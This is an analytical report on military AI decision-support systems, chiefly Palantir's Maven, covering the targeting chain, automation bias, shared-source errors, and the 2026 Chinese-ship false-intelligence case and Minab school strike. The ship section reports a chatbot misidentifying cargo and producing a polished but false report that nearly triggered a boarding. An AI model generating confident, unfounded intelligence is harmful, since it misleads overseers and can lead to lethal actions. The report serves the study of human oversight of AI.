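# Cascading Errors and Operator Trust in Military AI Decision-Support Systems

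## What military decision-support systems do, and who checks them

A military decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends an action, while a person formally makes the decision. Such systems sort drone video and intercepted radio traffic, mark objects in satellite images, rank possible targets, match weapons to them and estimate how many civilians a strike might kill. Armed forces have used computers for this kind of help since the air-defence networks of the 1950s. Newer systems add machine learning, which lets software recognise a vehicle in a picture, and large language models, which answer questions in ordinary language and draft plans.

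An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. With a decision-support system, a person must still act before anything happens, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. The two differ only in this last step, and the same image-recognition model could be used in either. US policy makes the same distinction. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that generates target recommendations. They object that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". In their view, a person can have full formal authority over a decision and still choose only among options the software has presented.

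### One target, from sensor to strike

Armed forces divide the work differently, and in urgent cases staff complete several steps within minutes. The example below roughly follows the American sequence for a truck-mounted missile launcher parked at night beside a warehouse on the edge of a town.

In an example very close to one given by Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, American software can correlate a resident's Telegram message that a launcher drove past the house with a satellite's detection of emissions typical of military radios. Suppose a drone has also filmed the road. The software links the reports, opens a track (a running record of one detected object, with its position, motion and presumed identity) and draws a labelled box around a shape in the video. An analyst then decides on the identification by looking at the picture and considering whether the reports really concern one vehicle.

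In the next step, nomination, somebody proposes the launcher for the target list. Software can rank it against hundreds of other candidates and attach a confidence level, the sources and a first estimate of civilian harm. A targeting officer decides whether it goes forward. The ranking also determines which candidates nobody will look at that night, though this gets much less attention.

In vetting, intelligence staff check the evidence behind the nomination. They check whether the truck is still there, whether anyone sleeps in the warehouse, and whether there is a school or clinic next door. Software can fetch older images and search the lists of protected sites, and the staff decide whether the evidence is good enough. This check helps most when staff look at new evidence, because querying the database that produced the nomination only returns the same entry.

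A military lawyer (a judge advocate in US forces) then advises on whether the attack would be lawful. The lawyer considers whether the launcher is a military objective, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and what precautions are feasible. Software can calculate a blast radius and estimate who is inside it, but whether the harm would be excessive is a judgement that no calculation can settle. Any earlier mistake about who is in the warehouse also makes the estimate wrong.

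The commander who holds authority over that kind of target approves the strike, refuses it or asks for other options. In an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the target, a launcher, prepares to move, and an analyst asks the system for new options using only the assets already on station. The revised plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius. The commander and lawyer must weigh the launcher's possible escape against the added danger to civilians in the time that remains. The software's estimates of flight time and fuel are better grounded than its forecast of where the launcher's crew will drive, because they rest on physics. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warns that planners lack both accurate models and directly observed data for predicting human interactions.

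After a crew releases the weapon, software may guide it and keep the target in view. The only decision left to a person is whether to abort the strike, for example if a bus pulls up beside the targeted truck.

Damage assessment is the last step in the sequence and often starts the next one. Software can compare images from before and after the strike. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the American system used in that war could review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. An analyst decides whether the strike destroyed its target and whether it hit anyone else. A mistake here carries into the next round of targeting. For example, a launcher wrongly marked as intact draws a second strike on the same neighbourhood.

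At least five people have made a decision by the end, but only the first analyst had the job of examining the raw video closely. The others worked mainly from interpretations by the software and their colleagues. Designers and commanders choose the level of automation, meaning how much of the work to hand over to software, separately for each step.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented military decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 with computer vision for drone footage. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. The fullest public description of the system is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws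 on public demonstrations, a recent book by the journalist Katrina Manson and unpublished Palantir documents.

Maven takes in drone and satellite video, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and documents. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, the system drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has drawn on more since. Its main output is a shared map. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around each possible target in live video, and analysts confirm or correct the label. When a user selects a target, Maven shows the available aircraft and weapons, compared by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that this work used to be spread across eight or nine systems, and that people moved detections between them by hand.

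Maven uses language models through a Palantir layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS lists three tools: one analyses uploaded documents, one provides interactive assistants, and one lets staff build new functions without writing code. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that the models can also take in thousands of computer-vision detections, look for patterns over time, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. That last use is the kind of prediction about people that CSET warns about.

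Until 2026 the models in these systems came from Anthropic, whose model Claude was the first of its class on classified networks. Then Anthropic refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use, including in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. In March, The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported that multiple prompts and workflows in Maven depended on Anthropic's technology, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that Maven had switched models "months ago". Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Stan (2026), in *Palantir's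 Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, reports that in October Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, also named Google's models and open ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and said that users who build applications choose the model themselves. These changes matter to anyone who supervises operators, because a person who has learned over months where one model tends to make mistakes does not automatically know where its replacement does.

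Maven has also spread fast. It had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. By September it had more than 100,000, a Pentagon official said at a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), so at least half of them had used it for less than nine months. Every regional command had it by March, when the Pentagon ordered in a memo that it become a permanent budgeted programme (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

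In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS says was ten times what was possible before the system existed. That day they hit a girls' school in Minab. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that after three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. The White House reported a total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. These figures count the targets US forces hit, but they do not separate targets that software found from targets that analysts had listed years earlier, and they do not include an error rate. An error rate of 1% would mean 130 mistakes among 13,000 targets.

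### Why armed forces want them

Much of the case for this software is that it can do work people were not doing at all. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones sometimes filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage. Even careful analysts cannot protect civilians who appear only in footage that nobody watches. In 2022 the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, recalls that his colleagues used to spend 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it.

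Speed is the second attraction, since a mobile launcher may be gone within minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says AI tools have turned work that took hours or days into seconds, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. He also gives the official assurance that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion, which had more than 2,000. Sankar, who is selling the product, says that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and that one person can now do it in four hours. If he is right, that planner has an average of 14.4 seconds per strike, before anyone else reviews the plan.

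People also make serious errors without AI. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members, under stress and in a gunfight with Iranian boats, reported that it was descending towards them. A system that had made the climb impossible to overlook might have saved the aircraft. Tired and frightened people misread screens and miscopy coordinates, so a fair assessment of decision-support software compares its performance with theirs rather than with perfection.

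The comparison is hard to judge from public evidence. CSIS writes that Maven speeds up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the measure it offers is headcount, which reflects output rather than accuracy. Critics have no error figures either. Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, fears approval could become "a mere formality", but this is a concern about a known human tendency rather than a finding about Maven. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how the system had performed in Iran.

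### How reliance goes wrong

Amaral worries about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its lack of an alert, over other available evidence. For example, an air-defence officer might hear a friendly pilot on the radio but believe the screen that labels the aircraft "hostile". *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the two usual forms of this bias. In an error of commission, a person acts on the machine's wrong advice, as an American Patriot battery did in 2003 when it shot down a British Tornado that the system had classed as an enemy missile. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, like an analyst who overlooks a launcher in plain view because no yellow box appeared around it.

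People also err in the other direction, by rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have given a better result. This is called algorithm aversion. For example, a commander who once saw the software mistake a water tanker for a launcher might now dismiss its correct warnings. Kahn and colleagues include a case involving Aegis in which bias against the automation caused the harm, so training people only to be suspicious would be a poor remedy.

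The aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its accuracy in the current situation warrants. Suppose a hypothetical detector is right 95% of the time over open desert and 70% of the time over a town, where civilians are more likely to be present. An analyst with calibrated trust would spend far longer checking the urban detections. An analyst who assumed the detector's average accuracy applied everywhere would trust it too little over the desert and too much over the town.

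Calibration depends on situation awareness, which is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. An air-defence officer with situation awareness knows which tracks are airliners, why one of them has just turned, and where it will be in two minutes.

Two more terms describe the chain of steps rather than the person. Tight coupling between steps leaves little time or slack to notice and stop a fault. For example, if an approved target goes straight to an aircraft already overhead, an analyst who has doubts ten minutes later is too late to stop the strike. In a cascade, one fault causes another or disables the next step, so the harm grows. For example, an old database entry lists a building as a barracks, so the ranking software places it high. The damage estimate then includes no civilians because barracks hold soldiers, and the lawyer relies on that estimate.

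### Are such accidents normal?

People have long disagreed about whether careful operators can stop cascades. The American sociologist Charles Perrow studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and argued, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however well people run them. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see, so small faults combine in ways nobody has rehearsed. In a tightly coupled system, the effects spread before anyone has understood them. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, not because they happen often.

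Safety devices are themselves parts of the system, so each one adds new interactions. Perrow doubted that one organisation could manage a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires drilled procedures under central control.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, responded by pointing to organisations that should have failed under this theory but seldom did, including air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. Researchers call these high-reliability organisations. On carriers, they saw several people watch the same landing, and found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck could halt flight operations. When the pace of operations increased, authority moved from the most senior person to whoever knew most about the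 problem. The same organisation could therefore combine drill with improvisation, but this required constant training and a good deal of deliberate duplication.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the American record with nuclear weapons, which looked like the best case for high reliability. He found a series of near-accidents, some of which began in the safety measures themselves, and his conclusion was closer to Perrow's view. But Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, because every accident supports it and a decade without one can always mean that the accident has not happened yet.

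Perrow's argument is useful for targeting because it treats coupling as partly a choice. Maven is unavoidably complex because it draws on at least 179 data sources, but a strike that staff plan over weeks has slack, while a strike on a moving launcher has almost none. The encouraging Berkeley findings come from places with quick feedback and equipment that crews know well. A deck crew sees within seconds that a landing has gone wrong, but a targeting cell may not learn for weeks, or ever, that it hit the wrong building. Maven's operators also had to get used to new language models within months of the first strikes on Iran.

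## How one error passes through a chain of checks

At least five people make a decision between the first sensor reading and a strike, but they provide five separate chances to catch a mistake only if they look at different evidence. If they all rely on one database entry or one piece of software, a fault there, called a shared-source error, can get past everyone. American forces had two such errors in the first months of the 2026 Iran war. In one, a chatbot misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship, and officials noticed just in time. In the other, an outdated record listed a school in the Iranian town of Minab as part of a naval base, and nobody corrected it before American forces struck the school.

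### Tracing an error

An investigator can trace an error by listing the steps and recording what the person or program at each step actually looked at. The investigator then follows every input to its source and marks the ones that share an origin. A map label, a priority score and a written summary can look like separate pieces of evidence even when they all come from one line in a database. Finally, the investigator asks what evidence would have exposed the fault at each step, and whether the person there could have obtained it in the time available.

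Suppose a ten-year-old database entry lists a two-storey building as a barracks. The army moved out three years ago and a clothing workshop with 60 employees moved in, but nobody changed the entry.

| Step | What it relies on | Depends on the old entry? | What would expose the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software ranks the target | The entry | Yes | A recent report or image of the building |
| Analyst vets the target | The entry and last week's satellite image | Partly | Comparing that image with one from ten years ago |
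| Software estimates civilian harm | Building type from the entry, blast radius | Yes | A count of people going in and out by day |
| Lawyer gives advice | The harm estimate and the analyst's summary | Yes | The date of the entry |
| Commander decides | The ranking, the estimate and the legal advice | Yes | The date of the entry |

Only the vetting analyst has new evidence about the building, and it helps only if the analyst compares the two images. The lawyer and the commander can still catch other mistakes, such as a munition that is too large, but they have almost no chance of catching this one. Some remedies take little effort. For example, printing the date of the entry at the top of the file would give the lawyer and the commander a reason to ask for a newer image.

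A useful test of whether two inputs are separate is whether a mistake in one would change the other. A mistake in the database would not change the satellite image, because the camera records the workshop whatever the database lists, but it would change the harm estimate.

The same table is useful both before a system enters service and after an accident. An investigator already knows which input was wrong, so the mistake may seem more obvious than it was at the time. Listing all the inputs, including the correct ones, gives a fairer picture of the information the staff had.

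### What a shared source does to the odds

Suppose three reviewers check every target, and each misses 20% of the errors that their evidence could reveal. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss an error is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so about 8 of every 1,000 such errors get through.

Now suppose that half of all errors lie in a record that all three reviewers rely on and none can check. Those 500 errors all get through. The reviewers miss 4 of the other 500, at the same rate as before, so 504 of the 1,000 errors survive, or about 50%. That is 63 times as many as before, even though the reviewers are just as careful.

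If a share *s* of errors lies in the common record, and each of *n* reviewers misses a share *m* of the rest, the share that gets through is *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*ⁿ. Adding reviewers can shrink only the second term. In this example, a fourth reviewer would cut the total from 504 to about 501 per 1,000. If instead one of the original three gets a new drone picture and uses it to catch 80% of the mistakes in the record, only 104 errors get through. Even if the common record holds only 5% of errors, about 58 in 1,000 get through, seven times as many as with independent reviewers.

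Real cases are rarely this stark, since a reviewer may happen to know the town or distrust an old date. But the problem may not show up in the usual figure for a reviewer's accuracy. If testers plant mistakes that a careful reader could find in the file, they measure *m* and learn nothing about *s*. To estimate *s*, they have to compare a random sample of records with evidence from outside the database.

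Shared-source errors are older than AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens, because the CIA had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. According to The New York Times (2026), military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that none of the databases for validating targets held the embassy's correct location, so a planner could have consulted several of them and found no disagreement.

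A second AI model may not provide an independent check on the first either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. This evidence is civilian, and the models answered test questions separately instead of passing work to one another. Still, it is a good reason not to multiply two models' error rates as if their errors were independent.

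### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulating in the US military stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN reporters Lillis and Cohen (2026) made this public in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their account relies on four anonymous sources.

The report began when an analyst at Special Operations Command queried an AI chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the document that lists its cargo, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went out to the rest of the military.

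The report's readers acted on it. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials investigated further only just before the operation, according to the passage of CNN's text in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that AI had helped to generate the report and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

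Everyone who used this report to plan the boarding depended on one identification. The same chatbot interpreted both the public information and the classified intercepts, so one misreading could affect the whole result. The two could have served as separate sources if an analyst had read each one and drawn a conclusion from it. A second office that had received only the finished report could not have confirmed the identification. The check succeeded because officials went back to the underlying intelligence.

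The second use of AI probably did a different kind of harm. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers would have asked questions about a chatbot's answer pasted into an email that they didn't ask about a properly formatted report. Nobody has suggested that the second use introduced a new mistake about the cargo.

Preparing to board also gave officials time to look again, since a boarding party needs aircraft, a plan and a ship within reach. The boarding would also have revealed the cargo, but only after armed Americans were on a Chinese vessel.

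CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to its questions. Schuler's account omits the name of the chatbot, the wording of the query and the detail in the intelligence that led to the wrong answer. It also omits whether a supervisor reviewed the report before it went out and why officials eventually took a second look. The reason for that second look matters most to anyone designing safeguards. If a rule required staff to open the original intelligence before any boarding, the rule worked, though very late, but if one officer happened to be suspicious, the next false report may get further.

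It is also unclear how much the analyst contributed to the mistake. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, while CNN's text attributes it to the chatbot. Both can be true, because an analyst who passes on a machine's wrong answer also makes a mistake, called an error of commission.

Research on civilians helps explain this kind of error. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) describes Wharton research in which people using language models spent less and less time scrutinising the results. They relied on a model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that a popular chatbot's default responses made people more confident but brought them no closer to the truth, much as if they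 had been shown only evidence for what they already believed.

Neither study tested intelligence analysts at work, so we cannot use their results to estimate how often analysts make such mistakes. But the Princeton result gives investigators a reason to check whether the analyst's query already mentioned nuclear components. If it did, the chatbot's answer may simply have reflected the analyst's suspicion. A neutral question about the cargo would point to a different fault, such as a misread term in the manifest.

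The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI require systems to be traceable, but CNN reports that military organisations use different AI systems with different safety procedures, and that no single standard governs how they verify the systems' output. Linking every factual claim in a report to the intercept or document behind it would be a modest improvement. The first reader could then make the check that officials made when the aircraft were already flying.

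### The school in Minab

The record that led to the Minab strike had been wrong for years. The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school shared a block with a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, and its building had once been part of that base. The New York Times found from satellite images that a fence went up between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls turned blue and pink. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), a Turkish outlet's account of a CNN investigation, describes an image from December 2025 in which dozens of children are playing in the yard.

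The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an American analyst did notice the changes and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool was not connected to the official target database, MIDB, so the note never reached commanders. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

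Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the database. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after the analyst raised concerns. In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defence official says there are several layers of oversight when analysts first designate a building, but nobody necessarily reviews it again until commanders consider a strike.

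News accounts differ on the age of the information. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, says the imagery was seven years old, while Harici reports that the records for the base were more than ten years old. Both may be right, since the imagery and the database records could differ in age. A record written before the fence went up would have described the compound correctly at the time, but images from about 2019 would already have shown the fence. If reviewers used images of that age, they had evidence of the change and either missed it or did not understand it. Newer images alone might not have prevented the strike.

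In the weeks before the war, analysts had thousands of targets to update. Harici reports that they prioritized moving targets and sites that posed an immediate threat to US forces. Fixed facilities had lower priority, and analysts did not update the record for the Minab base. Old records in the databases carried warnings that they needed to be revalidated, and a senior officer had to approve each target before it could join a strike list. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports for CNN that senior commanders bypassed these warnings. Two sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

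Officers at US Central Command then turned the outdated data, which came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), into coordinates. The DIA had labelled the building a military target. Officers are supposed to check old DIA data against material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery. In March, investigators did not yet know why this had not happened, according to The New York Times.

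It is also uncertain whether anyone formally vetted the target, a step that is optional under US doctrine. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that nobody has established whether that review included vetting. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes another chance to catch the error. Reviewers would normally look over targets again in the final 24 to 48 hours and could ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new images. Military experts said it was unclear whether anyone had asked for that comparison.

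The school was hit at around 10:45 a.m., about an hour after the bombing of Iran began, according to a provincial governor cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Just Security, a law and policy journal, identifies the weapon as the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy fires from ships. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* notes that the Pentagon classes it as a precision-guided munition. Precise guidance could not protect the children, because the mistake was in the choice of target.

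Sources differ on how many people the strike killed. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian harm, used dozens of sources to identify victims by name and recorded at least 157 killed and 95 wounded. Michigan Public (2026) gives at least 165 dead, and The New York Times attributes a figure of at least 175 to Iranian officials. Cohen reports that Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, a total of 182. All these sources report that many or most of the dead were children. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, calls the strike the deadliest reported of the war.

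The military's preliminary inquiry found in March that the United States was responsible. An officer from outside Central Command then led a fuller investigation and submitted a report in April, but Central Command held on to it. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) covered a demand for its release on 13 July. The report was still unpublished when Kaine wrote on 24 July. Almost everything known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials and satellite images.

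Cohen found that a second review was also missing. After a notable strike, DIA analysts would almost always carry out a third stage of damage assessment, examining all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but as of early July nobody had ordered this for Minab. One source said that it could have run alongside the independent investigation. A US official disagreed, saying that the investigation was meant to replace it. The official attributed the delay to failures that "went back years" and involved several layers of possible missteps. Meanwhile, Central Command restricted the interview records to a handful of officers, so commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them.

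### What caused the Minab strike?

Some people blame reliance on AI, while others blame bad data, a shortage of staff or the commanders who approved the target. Each explanation leads to a different remedy, so it matters which one the evidence supports.

Suspicion first fell on AI, but no public evidence shows that Maven proposed this building. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth with questions about the use of AI in the strikes, and they had reason to ask. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and senior officials quoted by Klare said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets. However, The New York Times reports that Claude does not create targets directly, although it works with Maven to identify points of interest. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely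 to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources say the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this base had probably been on a list for years.

These denials deserve some caution, because they come largely from anonymous people and the Pentagon has a stake in Maven's reputation. Maven's logs could settle the matter, since they should show whether the software ranked or recommended the site, which staff opened its record, and what they saw on the screen. If a planner took the base from an old list without a recommendation from the software, automation bias towards Maven is not the explanation.

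AI may have contributed indirectly by making the pace possible. The Substack essay *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* doubts that AI caused this mistake but accepts that Maven and Claude may have enabled the rush to a thousand targets. Planning documents could help show whether commanders chose the number of first-day strikes because the software could process that many. If they did, the software helped create the time pressure, even if it never displayed the school. If they had settled on the number beforehand, this argument is much weaker.

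Bad data is the better documented explanation. The building was on the list because of an obsolete entry, and the analyst's 2019 note was in a tool that the target database could not read. Investigators could test how much this mattered by giving one group of experienced analysts the target file as it stood on 27 February, and another group the same file with the note and a current image added. If only the second group rejected the target, the missing information would be enough to explain the approval. If both groups approved it, the problem would be how analysts interpreted the evidence.

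If CNN's sources are right about the warnings, bad data cannot be the whole explanation. The later reporting suggests that the database had given reviewers a reason to doubt the target, although Albergotti wrote in March that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to do so.

Others blame staff shortages. Harici reports that cuts under Hegseth reduced Central Command's civilian-harm specialists from ten to one. A former Pentagon official quoted by TribLive called the strike a natural result of such cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career over two decades and that he could barely find people to fill the jobs in 2017.

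The recent cuts cannot explain why the entry was wrong, because an analyst found the change in 2019 and the building then stayed on the list for years before Hegseth took office. The cuts might explain why nobody caught the error in the final weeks. The specialists' work queue would be useful evidence of whether they usually reviewed fixed targets like this one before the cuts, and whether the Minab file ever reached the one specialist who remained. If the old team of ten would never have seen the file, restoring the team would not prevent a similar error.

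Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes repeated alerts, built into the platform that staff used to develop targets. The severity of the commanders' failure depends on how many targets carried the same alert. If it appeared on 30 of 1,000 files, commanders could have had those 30 rechecked. If it appeared on 900, they could not have used it to pick out the dangerous files, and by going ahead they accepted the risk for the whole list. An investigator would also want to know how many of the other flagged targets turned out to be wrong.

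On the public evidence, the most likely explanation is that the obsolete record put the school on the target list and the decision to bypass the warnings kept it there on the last day. Staffing and the pace that AI allowed may have made both more likely, but the evidence for that is weaker. Time pressure is less of an excuse here than it would be for a mobile launcher, because a naval base cannot move. The strike could have waited for a new photograph unless planners had a military reason to hit that building in the first hour.

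Some targeting experts would respond with more automation. The Decoder describes a proposal for software that would compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. The Pentagon has since announced an initiative on AI agents. The error-tracing method supports the proposed check, because a public map does not depend on the military's own record. The check might well have worked in Minab, because Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. But it would have produced another warning, and commanders were already bypassing the warnings they had.

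## Choosing which steps to automate

The proposed check against public maps could show the school's listing beside the target file, mark the target as doubtful, recommend removing it, or take it off the strike list until an officer puts it back. All four versions use the same listing, but a hurried commander can ignore a mark in a file far more easily than a missing target. Whoever fields a decision-support system has to choose a level of automation for every step, and a level that suits one step may be dangerous at the next.

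### Four functions, each with its own level

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting. *What to Automate* (2013) calls the function the machine supports the type of automation, as distinct from its level. A hospital could combine levels by letting software diagnose a patient on its own while leaving the treatment to a doctor.

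Many researchers rate the automation of decisions on a ten-step scale that Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. Near the bottom, the machine lists the options. Higher up, it narrows them to a few, and then suggests one. At level five, it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level six it does so unless a person vetoes it within a set time. At the top, it acts and ignores the person. If the operator doesn't respond because they are confused or looking at another screen, the weapon fires at level six but not at level five.

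The table applies the four functions to Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, and to a targeting platform like Maven.

| Function | Patriot battery | Targeting platform |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | Radar scans the sky and the software opens tracks | Software collects drone video, satellite images and intercepts |
| Analyse it | Software or an operator labels each track friend, unknown or hostile | Vision models label objects, and analysts confirm or correct them |
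| Select a decision | Software puts threats in order and recommends which to engage | Software ranks targets and compares weapons, and a commander chooses |
| Act | An operator authorises the launch, or the system fires unless an operator stops it | A person orders the strike, and a crew carries it out |

When a commander orders a strike from a list that software ranked, the action is manual, but much of the decision is not.

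### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument against automating everything one can. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to specify and leave the operator the rest, mostly rare and confusing cases that are the hardest to handle. The machine also takes over the routine work that kept the operator in practice. When it fails, the operator must handle an abnormal situation with rusty skills and little idea of what has happened in the last few minutes.

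Supervising the machine is also difficult. Bainbridge pointed out that even motivated people cannot keep their attention for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Checking the machine's decisions can be harder still. If designers install a computer because it weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator cannot repeat the calculation in time to check it and can only judge whether the answer looks acceptable.

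Hawley, who worked with Army air-defence systems for more than 35 years, mostly as a psychologist, describes the same pattern in *Patriot Wars* (2017). A general who had to explain the 2003 shootdowns asked him how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The same could happen to an image analyst who spends a year confirming yellow boxes over open desert. That analyst gets little practice at finding launchers without the boxes, and will need that skill most over a town, where the detector does worse.

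### What the experiments found

Bainbridge made her argument without measurements. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested it by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if the machine did more within one function or took over a later one. For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if performance always rises with automation and −1 if it always falls, and then averaged the results.

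When the automation worked, more of it was associated with better performance (an average of 0.51). When it failed and people had to do the job by hand, more automation was associated with worse performance (−0.34). Situation awareness also fell as automation increased (−0.29). Workload seemed to fall too (−0.24), but that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls.

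The losses were most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In targeting, this is the difference between "this is probably a launcher" and "strike this launcher with that aircraft". One plausible reason is that people who get only an assessment still have to work out what to do, so they keep track of the situation.

The evidence for the losses is thin, because only nine of the 18 experiments measured how well people took over after a breakdown. Five of these found that people did worse with more automation, two found no difference, and two found an improvement, one of them tiny. A complete breakdown is also easy to notice, whereas the greater worry in targeting is software that keeps running but gives a wrong answer.

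Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the result applies to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone but students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. In their own later experiment, licensed nuclear operators worked in a full control-room simulator with four levels of automated procedures. More automation made no difference to routine performance or workload, and it improved situation awareness, which had been predicted to decline. However, their published figures include no result for operators who had to take over by hand, so the experiment leaves the more worrying half of the trade-off untested.

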